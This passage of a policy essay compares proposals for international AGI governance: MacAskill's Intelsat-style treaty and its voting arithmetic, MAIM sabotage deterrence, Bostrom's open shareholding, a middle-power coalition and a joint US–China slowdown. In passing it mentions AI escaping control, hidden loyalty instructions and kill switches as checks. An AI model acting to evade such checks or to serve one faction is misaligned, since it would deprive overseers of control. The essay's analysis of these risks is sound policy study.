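The half of the pool split equally gives each of the 184 countries 5% ÷ 184, or about 0.03% of all equity. The countries have about 7.5 billion inhabitants, 1.4 billion of them in China, so the half split by population gives China 5% × 1.4 ÷ 7.5, or about 0.93%, for a total of roughly 0.96%. The treaty text suggests that members also get what non-members get, and if the founders share the pool too, China's portion falls to about 0.87%.

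If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, China would receive about $9.6 billion, or $7 per person. That is about 0.05% of its annual output of around $20 trillion. The United States would receive $520 billion. If the yearly profit were $10 trillion, China's payment would rise to $96 billion, still only about half a percent of its present output.

The formula treats China as one populous country among many. India, which has slightly more people but little prospect of building AGI first, would receive slightly more. A state with 10,000 inhabitants, such as Tuvalu, would receive about $27,000 per person, because half of the pool is divided regardless of population. The formula has attractions as a way of sharing wealth with the world, but most of the money meant to keep states out of the race to build AGI would go to states that weren't in it.

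In the earlier sketch, a state that won the race alone got 100, and a state with a 10% chance of winning needed a share worth more than 5 even if it fully trusted the promise. If winning alone means receiving all the profits, China's reserved equity is worth about 1 on that scale. The other benefits, chiefly trade and the pledge on sovereignty, would have to make up the difference, and the threat of exclusion would have to make racing less attractive.

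China could also become a member and buy equity. If it bought the whole 23%, the same $1 trillion profit would bring it $230 billion a year, not counting any share of the pool. Suppose the project needs $1 trillion of capital, states pay nothing for the reserved pool, and everyone else pays the same price per share. Then the buyers of the other 90% of the equity would provide all the capital, and China would pay 23/90 of it, or about $256 billion.

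Membership would give China a vote and the ability to buy frontier chips, a much better offer than good standing. It is also much harder for Washington to make, because the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022 and would have to relax those controls for a member. Refusing a willing applicant that meets the conditions is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, so whether the United States could keep China out by itself depends on how the organisation counts votes.

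### Can the United States decide alone?

The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, because they need a simple majority of votes, votes are proportional to equity, and it holds 52% of the equity. MacAskill intends this, because it makes decisions faster and the project more acceptable to the US government.

Major decisions need two-thirds. They include:

- choosing the company that develops AGI;
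- setting limits on the principles the AI must follow, for example that it may not be loyal to any one country or person;
- deploying a model or releasing its weights;
- judging whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcing or amending the treaty.

MacAskill wants real constraints on American power here, but whether the draft provides them depends on how votes are counted, which it leaves unsettled. Companies may buy part of the 23% but cannot vote, and the draft does not specify whether their shares still count towards the total. It is also unclear whether abstaining states can vote with their reserved equity. The treaty text lists influence over decisions as something members receive in addition, which suggests that abstaining states cannot.

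The next table shows the possibilities. The arithmetic is not MacAskill's either. Each row assumes that the shares it leaves out have no votes and do not count towards the total.

| Shares that count | US portion of the votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 points more |
| All except the abstaining states' 10% | 52/90 = 57.8% | No, it needs 8 points more |
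| All except 23% that companies own | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67% | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

If companies buy the whole 23% and their shares do not count, the United States passes the two-thirds test by itself. Other countries could prevent this by buying slightly more than 1 of the 23 percentage points, or more than 11 if abstaining states have no votes.

The timing of the share sales makes this worse. The organisation would sell the 23% in stages to finance successive training runs, so other countries would own little of it at first. Unless unsold shares count towards the total, the United States would have more power at the beginning than later, and that is when the members choose a company and the principles for its AI.

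If all the shares are counted instead, the nine founders hold 67%, just over the two-thirds they need. Together they could pass any measure, but if everyone else opposed it, the United States would need practically all of its eight partners. Even if China bought all 23% and every abstaining state voted with it, they would have 33%, just too little to block a measure.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, any major decision needs the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the vote share. With nine founders, that means six must agree, so the United States would always need five partners, and the Five Eyes countries could not decide alone. The draft treaty omits the requirement for two-thirds of the founders. This is probably an oversight, but it makes the treaty as drafted a much weaker check on American power.

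The nine founders together hold 67%, and if the eight smaller ones divide their 15% equally, the Five Eyes countries hold 59.5%. One reader of Forethought's post on the forum LessWrong attributed the full 67% to the Five Eyes, overlooked the founders' rule, and called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by those countries. The complaint is closer to the truth for ordinary decisions, which include some important matters under the draft. Changing the compute threshold is not on the list of major decisions, so unless a change counts as an amendment to the treaty, the United States could lower the limit for every country by its own vote.

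A simple fix would be for the drafters to copy the original Intelsat's voting rule or put the founders' rule into the treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat required the American votes plus a fixed number of others for important decisions, which made some allied support necessary no matter how the shares changed hands.

In the calculation about autocratic leaders, the danger stays at 20% if the United States can pass major decisions alone, because only one leader has to turn autocratic. If six founders must agree, all six leaders would have to, and the danger falls to 0.2⁶, or less than one in ten thousand, on the same generous assumption that leaders turn autocratic independently.

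### Why the United States and its partners might sign

The first argument for American participation is financial. Under the assumptions used for China's purchase, the United States would pay 52/90, or about 58%, of the capital and receive 52% of the profits. On a $1 trillion project, it would save about $420 billion compared with going alone. But a government that expects AGI to earn several trillion dollars a year would rather pay the full cost and keep all the profits.

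MacAskill lists other attractions. Foreign researchers might refuse to help build AGI for a single dominant country, and some American researchers might refuse to work for their own government without international partners, particularly if they dislike the president. These researchers might also accept strict security if the project were multinational. The founders could promise the United States first access to advanced chips, help suppliers expand and defend themselves against cyberattacks, and persuade other countries not to supply anyone not in good standing.

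The partners could also apply pressure. They might withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or build a rival project. MacAskill even lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He acknowledges that such demands look very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near and feared losing all their power. He also thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the project would require so little of the United States.

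The threat to withhold equipment is the most concrete. Forethought's Intelsat report points out that the United States depends on ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, and on TSMC in Taiwan. Neither is currently replaceable. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, and the leverage might disappear once the United States has its own chip industry or already owns enough chips to build AGI. The partners would have to use it early, while most of their leaders still doubt that AGI is coming.

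MacAskill recognises a similar difficulty on the American side. If US leaders see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, sharing costs is the main attraction, and allies will not threaten anything drastic. If leaders expect AI to improve itself so quickly that the economy could double every year, they have much more reason to pay for cooperation. An agreement is more likely in the second case, but he thinks leaders are more likely to believe something close to the first. Some would argue that the second case makes an agreement less likely, because a government that expects such growth, and expects to get there first, has the strongest reason to keep the gains for itself.

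The choice is easier for the other founders. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, they would have no control over it and no right to its benefits, so a 15% stake and a few vetoes are a clear improvement. Most abstaining states would also be better off, since they give up little and receive something in return. The argument is weaker for China, which could also continue its own effort.

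### Bureaucracy, leaks and concentrated power

A project with nine governments could be slow, which is dangerous if a rival catches up or if nobody reacts in time to an AI that is escaping control. To reduce delays, MacAskill would let the United States settle ordinary questions and leave the technical work to companies. This should help, but each decision Washington can make alone reduces the partners' influence and makes the project more like an American one.

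More partners also means more people who can leak. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by MacAskill's Forethought colleagues Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the security of centralised projects. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on each, and probably help from government agencies. It is also a more valuable target, so it could attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it employs more people in more buildings than the separate companies did, it may also give attackers more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether the better security would outweigh the greater effort to steal from the project. They think a single project is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources to keep trying.

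Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. Competing developers have the skill and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, such as a hidden instruction that makes an AI loyal to one person. They also have to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access to them. A single project would not have to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the American government than several companies could. Rules can preserve some of the benefits of competition. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and MacAskill's draft allows it to pass commercial rights to private firms. But these rules are less secure than competition between developers, because the project can change them.

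Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. MacAskill's main answers are kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders, though he suspects that the United States might not accept the switches. On LessWrong, a defender of Forethought's plan replied that private development concentrates power too. One company may pull ahead of the rest, and even if several stay level, their chief executives could all be Americans with similar opinions, who would be more of a clique than the leaders of several nations. That reply is a good one if the partner governments can block a decision, but they might not be able to under a treaty without the founders' rule.

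The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population and would own 67% of the equity. MacAskill calls this unjust to most people but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI. He proposes a temporary arrangement, with members negotiating definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. They could then take advice from much more capable AI.

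His definition of AGI, which is stricter than the usual one, weakens this concession. It requires AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of skill. Read literally, this includes plumbing and nursing. An AI might exceed every human scientist and strategist years before robots become cheaper than plumbers, and the five-year period would not start until then. The excluded countries would still be waiting to renegotiate with a coalition that already had superintelligence.

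## Deterring a national project by threatening sabotage

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a state loses its benefits if it sabotages a rival's AGI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of such sabotage could keep states from racing. The paper introduced MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a stand-off in which no government dares to start a project aimed at dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

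In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, no shared laboratory and no payments, so it is much easier to start than a consortium.

### From a bid for dominance to a stand-off

The argument begins with the fear that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, which no promise from that state would make acceptable to others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the developer lost control of its AI, it would endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its owner to stay in control.

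In their view, the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months matters little at an ordinary pace, but during a recursion the leader might make many years' progress in that time.

AI projects are also easy to disrupt. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Trying to protect a project against all of this would leave it behind its competitors. Rivals could interfere covertly, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strike data centres. If they also have a motive, their threat is credible, and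 a government that expects to lose its project before it benefits has little reason to start one.

States have sabotaged other countries' weapons programmes before. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, mention the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyber operations against Iran's programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These precedents show that governments are willing to sabotage a dangerous project, but they are weaker evidence about sabotage between the United States and China. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea went on to enlarge its arsenal.

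It isn't obvious whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, a complaint Wildeford and Delaney make in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they do not advocate attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that MAIM is partly both. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, and that the proposals are meant to make that temptation less dangerous. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can move to limits they can verify.

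### Measures to keep it stable

Left to itself, the temptation to sabotage could easily lead to war. MAIM's proponents want governments to take several precautions:

- **Clear steps of escalation.** States would let each other know which mild measures come before harsher ones, so that a rival can recognise an early act of interference as a warning.
- **Remote data centres.** Large ones would stand far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians.
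- **Transparency.** States would admit inspectors, some of them AI systems, and verify where advanced chips are.
- **Talks about red lines.** Governments would explain which activities they consider a threat to their security, and revise the list as AI changes.
- **Restraint in defence.** States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

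As a nuclear precedent for the last item, Barnett and Scher cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because good defences might have undermined deterrence.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Their version of the stand-off, "Threat of Sabotage", is broader than MAIM. Rivals who fear either domination or an AI that nobody controls might threaten sabotage, which could keep everyone's AI at a low level without international cooperation. They rate the risk of war as high both in this scenario and with an American national project, but the risk of losing control of AI as medium in this scenario and high with the national project. They are unsure how likely or stable the stand-off would be.

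### Watching a rival's progress

States can't stop a dangerous project they haven't noticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that detection is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might conceal its data centres or spread training over many of them. Even if the work is in the open, a rival may not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting AI would be. Rendall and colleagues observe that inspectors can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong.

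Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they don't think MAIM is to blame. Any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, they argue, and MAIM at least includes inspections to reduce it.

Bad intelligence is even more dangerous in a race once governments have announced that they will attack based on it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique from the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

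Barnett and Scher write that MAIM would be stable only if rivals could detect and respond to a country's secret advance beyond the permitted level of AI within its breakout time, the time it needs to make that advance. Governments could speed up detection by allowing more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies did with reconnaissance flights. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as navies destroyed ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But these steps take a lot of agreement, and Barnett and Scher note that the result would resemble a negotiated system for stopping dangerous AI worldwide. MAIM would then lose much of its practical advantage over a treaty.

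Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a natural progression. They think states won't rush to admit inspectors without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability provides one.

### Where the line is

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. In what Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem", China may never have an obvious moment to act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence.

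Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could draw the line at a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. They think rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting one, but concede that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

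A recursion is a better line than AGI, but it is still blurry. Rendall and colleagues suggest its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. People's share of that work could shrink slowly, with no clear point at which it reaches zero. A recursion also depends on what a state does with its chips, so a compute threshold for training runs, like those in the MAGIC and Intelsat proposals, could miss it. Since AGI can by definition do AI research, a state that has it could begin a recursion without building anything new.

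Deterrence also depends on how much time rivals have to respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that MAIM describes the strategic situation correctly but is unlikely to deter effectively or remain stable in its original form. One of his reasons, as Hendrycks and Khoja report it, is that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to act. They reply that most projections give months to years. Monthly inspections might be enough on that timeline, but they would be useless if a recursion took only days or weeks. If waiting for a recursion would leave too little time, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states agree on earlier triggers. But an earlier trigger would forbid activity that looks more like ordinary AI development, and a threat to risk war over it would be less credible.

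### If sabotage only delays the project

A state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. A further difficulty, according to Rehman and colleagues, is that a government that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway. The threat may therefore do little to deter it from going ahead.

The scale from the first section, on which being dominated counts as 0 and winning the race alone as 100, makes this concrete. Put today's balance of power at 50 and the cost of racing at 5, both invented numbers. A state that abstains keeps 50, assuming its rival also holds back. Suppose that a state that races wins unless rivals stop it, which they do with probability *p*, and that stopping it restores the old balance. Racing is then worth 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) − 5, and abstaining is better only if

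50(1 − *p*) < 5,

which means that *p* must be more than 90%. Few forms of sabotage are that dependable. If sabotage also cost the racing state another 20, through damage to its economy or a wider conflict, 64% would be enough. The threat deters better when it could do more harm, which also makes it more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a state that insists on racing. Threats to sabotage a recursion would push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it protected its project while refusing to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. They don't believe a state that foresaw all this would keep racing whatever the consequences.

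In the sketch, however, protection makes racing more expensive but also lowers *p* if it works. If spending another 5 on protection cuts the chance that rivals stop a state from 95% to 75%, racing becomes worthwhile for that state again.

A rival may only need to delay a project. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed the Americans by four months would have narrowed the gap, while a year's delay would have put China ahead and given the United States the same reason to attack Chinese projects. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath their article, counts the theft of model weights as sabotage because it reduces the gap between states, but theft leaves two governments with the dangerous model.

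### If the target hits back

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the credibility of the threat, because the target could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept possible American domination later rather than risk nuclear war now. The United States could make them more reluctant to attack by committing to massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

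In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats two further doubts from the RAND critique, which he co-wrote. The first is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The second is that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly answer the point that retaliation could deter the saboteur. Training a model is now considered normal and bombing a data centre an outrage, but they think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that the risk of sabotage deters a project even if nobody can tell who would be responsible.

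Anonymity would help a saboteur avoid reprisals. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early interference to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and the warning fails if the state mistakes the sabotage for a software fault or blames the wrong country. Their example of the American generals also counts against them, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid from cyberattack, it may protect American data centres too.

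Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a seemingly harmless activity in a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. They think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were evidently recursively improving itself. If they are right, the threat becomes more believable as the rival's AI advances, but by the time it is most believable there may be very little time left to act.

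### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

MAIM depends on projects remaining easy to disrupt. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer deterrence to racing because it makes each side slow its own development. But they warn that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible and that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

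RAND's researchers would rather make projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its own systems, partly by dispersing them. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because peace in the Cold War depended on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side's ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the nuclear comparison a poor test of MAIM, which is meant to prevent a project, not to punish an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and hope that it will deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress.

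Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many discoveries to take years to give anyone a real advantage. If so, rivals never face a single moment when they must attack or submit, and resilience is the sensible policy. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a short lead into dominance, rivals should fear a well-protected project most, because they can't stop it. Mazarr accepts that governments might attack because they mistakenly believe power is about to shift suddenly, but when he wrote, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to him to believe this.

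### Nothing extra for the state that abstains

A government that gives up its bid under MAIM keeps today's balance of power, provided its rivals are also deterred, but receives no models, revenue or equity. Wildeford and Delaney point out that it also gives up the chance to change that balance, which some Americans would like to do to make the world more liberal and democratic. Countries with no frontier project and no means of sabotage get no income or influence.

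MAIM's proponents say little about filling this gap. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will press reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone, but they don't describe the benefits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention negotiated benefit-sharing, but as something that could follow the stand-off, not as payment for giving up a national project. They treat a "CERN for AI" as a variant of the monopoly strategy they reject, so a joint project might become a target too. Barnett and Scher come closer to the consortium proposals by listing benefit sharing among the mechanisms that might turn a stand-off into a verified agreement.

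In the sketch, sabotage had to succeed more than 90% of the time to make abstaining the better choice. If an abstaining state also received a share worth 10, which it would lose by racing, 70% would be enough. A share could matter even more to a state that has no hope of winning, because deterrence alone gives it no reason to want its rivals' projects to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, with its weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting those projects or stealing their best models.

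## Alternatives to one central project: open shareholding, a second coalition, a halt

Supporters of MAIM see a joint project as one more bid for dominance. Other critics worry that governments would take too long to set one up, that most countries would end up depending on it, or that it would build superintelligence before anyone could control it. Their alternatives are selling shares in existing companies, forming a second coalition, or slowing everyone down.

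### Shares that anyone may buy

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors everywhere be allowed to buy their shares. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers this close to the status quo, since Alphabet, Meta and the leading designer of AI chips already trade publicly. He has no great confidence in the model and mainly wants to let people compare it with the alternatives.

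In the fullest version, a single "AGI Corp" sells stock to private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including rival powers, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some of its data centres are abroad, where the US government couldn't easily seize them. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending a signal. Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies and doesn't choose between the two.

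He thinks this suits a world in which AGI may be only a few years away, because the companies already exist, raise their own capital and operate under corporate law that courts have tested for generations. An American Manhattan Project would need huge public funding, and the companies' leaders, staff and investors would probably resist it. A laboratory modelled on CERN would have the same problems and would also have to keep secrets while employing staff from all over the world. An Intelsat for AGI is closer to his model because its members would earn a return, but it would still need a treaty and a lot of government money.

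Bostrom concedes that an official collaboration between governments might look more legitimate than an American corporation. The collaboration might also pay foreigners better. AGI Corp would owe most of its taxes to the country where it is incorporated, so foreign shareholders would receive a smaller share of the gains than their share of the stock.

He trusts property law more than treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have reason to oppose a seizure. This plan has the same commitment problem as the treaty-based plans, because these protections might not restrain a government that had AGI.

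### Who could buy, and what buying would change

Bostrom compares his plan with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates the coefficient for current stock ownership worldwide at about 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be 0.96. Open shareholding is therefore somewhat less unequal, but this is a weak test, because the national project excludes 95.8% of humanity.

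Poor countries do much worse under Bostrom's plan than under MacAskill's. MacAskill's formula would give Malawi, with about 22 million people, roughly 0.04% of the equity for free. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion (an illustrative figure), the same stake would cost Malawi about $2 billion under Bostrom's plan, more than a tenth of what the country produces in a year. Bostrom suggests that charities and public funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but nothing in his plan requires them to.

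Dividends also don't give a country AI of its own. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and Manning, lists technological self-determination for low- and middle-income countries among the usual reasons for sharing AI's benefits. A small shareholding would contribute little to self-determination.

China could afford a fifth of a $5 trillion company, which would cost $1 trillion, or about 5% of China's annual output. But Bostrom's illustration has classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and sales of the stronger classes might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would cast about 91% of the votes. China would have less than 2% of the votes if its 20% stake consisted of one-vote shares.

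These voting rights are the closest Bostrom comes to offering states shares in return for giving up their own projects. He suggests that the United States could offer the strongest shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports to its rivals. The ordinary shares have no such conditions, so China could buy them, keep its own project, and still collect dividends if it lost the race.

This makes a large difference in the sketch from the first section, where a state that raced gave up its share. If the state keeps its share whenever it loses, racing brings it only the difference between winning and the share, with probability *q*, at a cost of *c*. Abstaining is then better only if

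*q*(*W* − *kS*) < *c*.

With *W* = 100 and *c* = 5 as before, and complete trust in the promise, a state with a 10% chance of winning would need a share worth more than 50, instead of 5, to abstain. With a 40% chance, it would need more than 87.5 instead of 35. Washington could cancel the shares of any government that raced, but Bostrom wants to rule out that kind of seizure. Stronger legal protection for foreign shareholders therefore makes their shares less useful for enforcing abstention.

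Bostrom thinks shares might make rivals race with less urgency, but he doesn't claim they would persuade rivals to give up their projects today. He thinks they could be enough to do so if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. He also thinks the United States might refuse to export its most capable AI. A Chinese shareholder would then receive money but no access to that AI, and China would still have military reasons to build its own.

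The plan would also make some people extraordinarily rich. A commenter on LessWrong objects that it legitimises a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, have made the world more dangerous. A reply suggests a further tax well short of confiscation, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion.

### A second coalition of middle powers

Other countries could pool their resources and build frontier AI themselves. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They propose it for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computing facilities but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

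They argue that such a country otherwise has to choose between dependence and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, restrict its service, withhold the best models and dictate the terms of trade. If it avoids those models, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Free models with published weights don't solve the problem, because governments may forbid the release of models that become dangerous enough to matter for national security.

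Countries that train an AI model together can each pay a fraction of the cost, because training costs the same however many people use the model. The cost of using it still grows with the number of users in each country. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are unreliable, and others expect much higher ones.

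The next table uses the memo's chip counts. The last column is a separate calculation that applies the H100 speed used earlier for EFAI and assumes every chip works on a single run.

| Chips | Number (H100 equivalents) | Days to repeat Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 13 |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 63 |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 183 |
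| Five "gigafactories" the EU plans for 2027 | at least 500,000 | at most 29 |

Once the gigafactories are running, the middle powers could train a model as large as the largest of 2025, but the frontier will have advanced by then. America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, while the memo values the EU's commitments at a little over €20 billion. The partnership would also need American chips, so the US government could delay it.

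Abecassis and colleagues don't think a second coalition has to match American spending. They would bet on better algorithms and on reliable AI for industries that can't use systems they don't trust. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count measures how many might return rather than how many are available, because it includes people who left for California long ago.

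Under the memo's plan, members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive guaranteed access and licences, perhaps in proportion to what they put in. They would not promise to stop any projects of their own, and a state that stayed out of the race would receive no shares or other compensation for doing so.

### One more racer, or a better negotiator?

A middle power on its own has almost no chance of building AGI first, so a consortium could persuade it not to try by offering very little. A group of middle powers with a working frontier laboratory could demand votes and guaranteed access before it agreed to stop. Abecassis and colleagues expect such a group's models to give it valuable leverage in negotiations over AI, even if it never takes the lead. MacAskill also wants some democracies to unite before they approach the United States, and most of the partners in his Intelsat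 plan would be natural members of this group.

But this works only if the laboratory is real, and a real laboratory adds a competitor. With 500,000 chips, it could exceed MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. If it did so without permission, its members would lose their good standing under his treaty. A laboratory well behind the leaders would put little pressure on them, while one that caught up would give them less time to pause for safety.

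Abecassis and colleagues reply that responsible development would attract scarce researchers and push other developers to imitate it. It might, but they also promise members stronger armed forces and warn that latecomers risk lasting weakness, both familiar reasons to race. The partnership would gain the most bargaining power from a laboratory it was willing to merge or give up. But its members would be building that laboratory to avoid depending on anyone else, so they might refuse to part with it whatever they were offered. EFAI's budget is far too small for it to raise this problem yet.

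### Plan A: both leaders slow down

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together. Its scenario, which it published in July 2026, describes what it thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, their decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the deal as follows:

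1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that make them may deliver only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check.
2. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, where each can see what the other is doing.
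4. They set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the most brilliant people, and put those AIs to work on making superintelligence safe.

By the project's estimate, a country that used the hidden 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal gives the two governments roughly that long to finish the safety work.

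Plan A does not include a joint project. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others would keep using the monitored data centres to train models and sell them to customers worldwide. A reader of the project's announcement doubts that governments would allow this. The reader argues that if governments believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to require a deal with their main rival, they would probably take over the companies.

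Under Plan A, other states would follow the rules and receive data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs create, but little or no vote. This is very close to giving states shares in return for abandoning their own projects. However, Astral Codex Ten calls the sharing a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. It gives no formula for the share. The two powers could enforce the rules through their control of chips, so the other states would depend on their generosity.

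China gets something more valuable, an enforced tie in a race it is currently losing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the tie would make the deal fail. China would want access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the terms Washington would be most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The scenario avoids the American half of this problem by assuming an unusually wise president. Any consortium that included both countries would face the same dispute, because they would have to agree on who ends up ahead before agreeing on how to divide the profits.

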